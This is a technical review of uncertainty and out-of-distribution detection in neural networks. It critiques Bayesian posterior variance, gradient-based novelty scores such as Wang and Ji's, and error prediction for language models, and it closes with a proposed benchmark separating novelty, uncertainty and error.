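*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a more general form of the objection. Suppose a model class contains only two functions, which differ at every input, and one of them generated the data. Enough data from any small region will identify the right function, and the uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, including at inputs far outside that region. Bayesian inference has worked correctly, but its uncertainty can't be used to detect that those distant inputs are novel.

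Neural networks allow far more functions, but their priors still matter. D'Angelo and Henning study this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. After training on inputs X with noise variance σ², the variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X)[k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x).

If the kernel depends only on distance and decays with it, the first term is constant and the second is large only near training data. The variance then behaves roughly like a constant minus an estimate of the data's density, which makes it suitable for detecting novel inputs.

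For the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the first term of the variance, k(x, x), varies between inputs, and the kernel's values don't act like a measure of distance. The linearised Laplace variance has the same form, with k(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/a for unit noise. Its first term is ‖J(x)‖²/a, which can also be large or small for reasons unrelated to the training data.

D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network trained to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The most uncertain digit image had a much higher variance than the least uncertain picture of clothing, so the two groups overlap. Because this compares only the extremes, it doesn't show that digits are usually more uncertain than clothing.

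They also show that a better prior can make novelty detection worse. On data with a periodic pattern, a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for a kernel based on distance. But the periodic kernel also extends the pattern beyond the data, so its variance doesn't increase there. If the pattern does continue, this confidence is justified, and an alarm would correctly flag the input as novel even though the prediction isn't uncertain.

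*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that training data determine an answer only relative to a class of hypotheses, so an uncertainty estimator added after training can't supply limits that the class lacks. This is a good argument against treating a low score as proof that a prediction is right, but it doesn't rule out a score that usually ranks novel inputs above familiar ones.

### A detector that needs no posterior

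A detector only has to separate novel inputs from familiar ones, so it can work even if its score isn't a posterior variance. For CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient residual detected images of house numbers better than disagreement between retrained networks did. Seleznova and colleagues formalize this argument by defining a novel input as one outside the support of the training distribution. Their definition involves no prior over weights, and their score measures similarity between gradients, whether or not plausible networks disagree about the input.

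The model class still matters because it determines the gradients. For the linear classifier, the gradients at familiar inputs already span the plane, so the idealized detector of Seleznova and colleagues flags no input as novel.

A network may also never learn the features that distinguish a novel input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and a detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

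For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features of both familiar and novel images. Even this classifier, which had information no real detector has, couldn't fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar novel images. Its AUROC was below 0.95 even for the largest model. These results apply directly to gradient detectors that use only the final layer, because that layer's gradients contain little beyond the features. The researchers didn't test gradients from earlier layers, which may retain more of the difference between familiar and novel images.

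Their argument about large datasets is less decisive. They argue that epistemic uncertainty can't be the right measure of novelty, because the posterior narrows towards one set of weights as familiar data accumulate, yet novel inputs still exist. They tested this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on three classes, and detection worsened with more data until it was close to the single trained network's. However, they scored images by the highest class probability after averaging over the posterior. When the data constrain every direction, the logit variance is approximately J(x)G⁻¹J(x)ᵀ/n. A larger n shrinks every variance by the same factor, so the variance's effect on the averaged probability falls towards zero, but the ranking of inputs by variance doesn't change.

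Seleznova and colleagues make their definition less clear by adding that an input is effectively familiar only if the model can classify it correctly. A network can misclassify a photograph that is inside the support and correctly classify a noisy one that is outside it. Li and colleagues found a related problem with scores based on the network's confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network is reasonably unsure which label to give. These scores separated such photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

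### The guarantee of Wang and Ji

Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, tried to prove that gradients do measure epistemic uncertainty, even without access to the training data. Their argument starts from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under suitable conditions, as the number of examples n grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights, with covariance

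(nF)⁻¹.

Wang and Ji replace this covariance with σ²I for a small σ. Small random changes to the weights then stand in for draws from the posterior, and the length of the gradient limits how much those changes can move the prediction.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of weights and enough data to determine all of them. Neither assumption holds when weights outnumber examples. If the number of weights exceeds n times the number of outputs, F is singular and (nF)⁻¹ doesn't exist. With a prior, the variance along flat directions stays at 1/a, so the posterior never concentrates around a single set of weights.

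In the paper's supplement, Wang and Ji argue that the covariance shrinks because F is bounded. But an upper bound on F doesn't bound its inverse. Bounding the inverse requires every eigenvalue of F to stay above some positive number. Even unlimited data can't ensure this in a ReLU network, because a unit's weights can be rescaled without changing any output, so F always has eigenvalues of zero.

Replacing the covariance with σ²I causes a problem even when F has an inverse. Suppose a model has two weights and F has eigenvalues 1 and 100. The posterior variances are then 1/n and 1/(100n). Both go to zero as n grows, and so does their difference from σ²I, but one remains 100 times the other. Wang and Ji's bound on the distance between the two distributions includes a term for the mismatch in shape. In this example, that term is at least 0.90 for every n and σ, while the distance itself can't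 exceed 1. If the theorem did apply, it would support weighting the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix rather than using the gradient's plain length.

Wang and Ji's bound for finite data also requires the number of training examples to be much larger than the square of the number of weights. For a network with 11 million weights, that square is over 100 trillion, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. They acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to meet, but suggest that with large datasets and data augmentation, the assumptions don't have to be met strictly.

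They also argue that the loss gradient vanishes at familiar inputs. Their proof assumes that all examples near an input share one label and that the trained weights fit these examples as well as possible. The gradient then vanishes because the network fits the label with full confidence. If the labels of nearby familiar inputs vary randomly, the gradient for each possible label stays large, although more data wouldn't help predict them.

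Their final score sums the squared loss gradient over all possible labels, weighting each by the square root of its predicted probability. For two classes with probabilities q and 1 − q, it is

[√q (1 − q)² + √(1 − q) q²] ‖J(x)‖².

The bracket is 0.35 at q = 0.5 and 0.03 at q = 0.999. An ambiguous familiar input can therefore score 11 times as high as a confidently classified one with an equally long prediction gradient. The square root reduces this effect, since the ratio is 250 under an earlier score that weights the gradient's length by the probability itself.

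The method also gives later layers more weight and averages gradients over slightly perturbed copies of the input. It achieved the following AUROCs in 2024.

| Training data and novel data | Wang and Ji | Earlier gradient score | Output entropy | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.919 |
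| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.911 | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.807 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.881 | 0.800 | 0.534 | 0.801 |

These were good results for a method that needs no training data, but the theory explains little of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the square-root weighting raised the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.814, and favouring later layers raised it to 0.873. Wang and Ji also chose the settings based on performance across their experimental tasks, which a user without novel examples couldn't do.

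Their method was much better than output entropy at detecting novel inputs. On familiar images, though, it was hardly better at separating right from wrong predictions, averaging 0.904 to entropy's 0.902 on a scale where 1 is best. When they used the scores to choose which images to label next, the resulting networks averaged 48.8% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for entropy and 44.1% for the Laplace approximation.

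### Wrong answers from language models

In March 2026, Grünefeld and colleagues tested whether gradients predict errors in question answering. They ran four language models on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For each answer, they averaged the predicted probabilities p of its tokens and computed the squared length of this average's gradient with respect to the weights, without any curvature matrix. They also averaged an output variance, p(1 − p), over the tokens.

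Here the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For self-assessment, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
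| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Self-assessment | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the kind of mistake the model makes. A model may recall a wrong fact as confidently as a right one, in which case small changes to its weights do not reveal the mistake. On TruthfulQA, a popular answer competes with a true one, and they suggest the gradient reflects this conflict.

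The evidence for this reading is weak. The gradient norm's score rose by only 0.03 between the benchmarks, less than its standard deviation of 0.07 on each, and output variance did equally well on both. Most of the reversal comes from self-assessment, which fell from 0.69 to 0.55. However, adding the gradient to output variance on TruthfulQA improved the score from 0.60 to 0.63, a statistically significant gain. Results also varied by model, with the gradient alone reaching 0.63 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and output variance working better for both Llama models.

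This experiment tests whether the score predicts errors, not whether it detects novelty. It doesn't sort the questions into familiar and novel ones, and a wrong answer that repeats a misconception common in the training text should get a low novelty score. The experiment also doesn't test Fisher weighting, because it uses the identity matrix, which leaves out the comparison with training gradients. A Fisher-weighted score could therefore detect novelty well even if this experiment gives a near-chance result.

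Novelty would be difficult to test directly on these models. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as out-of-distribution for a modern language model, since its training data are vast and often undisclosed. The paper tests novelty on image classifiers instead.

Epistemic uncertainty in a language model need not come from the weights. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as whatever uncertainty an available experiment could reduce. If a user asks for a post announcing a new job without giving the intended length or audience, a clarifying question would settle both, while more training data might not. Such a request can be familiar and still uncertain, and a gradient with respect to the weights measures only one possible source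 of uncertainty.

### One posterior, different rankings

Epistemic uncertainty can be measured in more than one way, even with a fixed posterior over the weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines it as the loss a model could expect to avoid by learning the true class probabilities, so the measure depends on the choice of loss. Log loss gives the mutual information between the label and the model, which is above zero whenever models drawn from the posterior disagree about the class probabilities. With zero-one loss, the measure is above zero only if they disagree about the most likely class.

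Mutual information and the zero-one measure can rank two images in opposite orders. Suppose that two networks are equally plausible. For the first image, one network gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.60. For the second, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.46. The mutual information, measured with natural logarithms, is 0.143 for the first image and 0.005 for the second. The zero-one measure is 0 for the first image, because both networks choose the same class, and 0.04 for the second.

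Hofman and colleagues found that the best uncertainty measure depends on the task. Mutual information worked best for detecting novel images. With a Laplace approximation for a CIFAR-10 network, it reached an AUROC of 0.865 on images of house numbers, compared with 0.826 for the zero-one measure. For choosing which images to label, the zero-one measure gave the highest accuracy with the fewest labels.

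Hofman and colleagues prove that if a model may decline to answer and its beliefs are accurate, the best order for rejecting inputs is by total expected loss, including the part due to randomness in the labels. For example, declining to answer is sensible for an input with purely random labels, even though it has no epistemic uncertainty. They also caution that the advantage of mutual information may depend on the kind of novel image.

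### Evidence that would separate the three

A benchmark can distinguish novelty, uncertainty and error only if it includes cases where one is present without another. A researcher who controls the training data can construct four such cases.

| Case | Novel | Plausible models disagree | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned pattern that continues outside the data | Yes | No | No |
| A shortcut that every training run finds and that then fails | Yes | No | Yes |
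| A familiar kind of input with few, noisy labels | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| A familiar input with many random labels | No | No | Often |

A novelty score should be high in the first two cases. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be high only in the third, and an error predictor mainly in the second and fourth. A researcher would need to check each property separately. They can establish novelty by withholding part of the data from training, and error by comparing predictions with labels. To check epistemic uncertainty, they can add labelled examples of the same kind, retrain the model, and see how much its predictions change.

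As another check, D'Angelo and Henning suggest sampling inputs where a score is low and seeing whether they resemble the training data. This avoids having to choose novel datasets in advance and test whether the score is high on them. Applied to a gradient score, the method could find unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts, whether or not the network's predictions on them are uncertain.

A researcher could train several copies of a language model on a known corpus edited to omit some facts, repeat some false claims, and include contradictory statements about other facts. Questions about the omitted facts would test novelty, those about the false claims would test confident error, and those about the contradictions would test uncertainty that more text might or might not resolve. Comparing the plain gradient norm with a Fisher-weighted score on the same questions would show whether the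 training gradients help detect any of the three.
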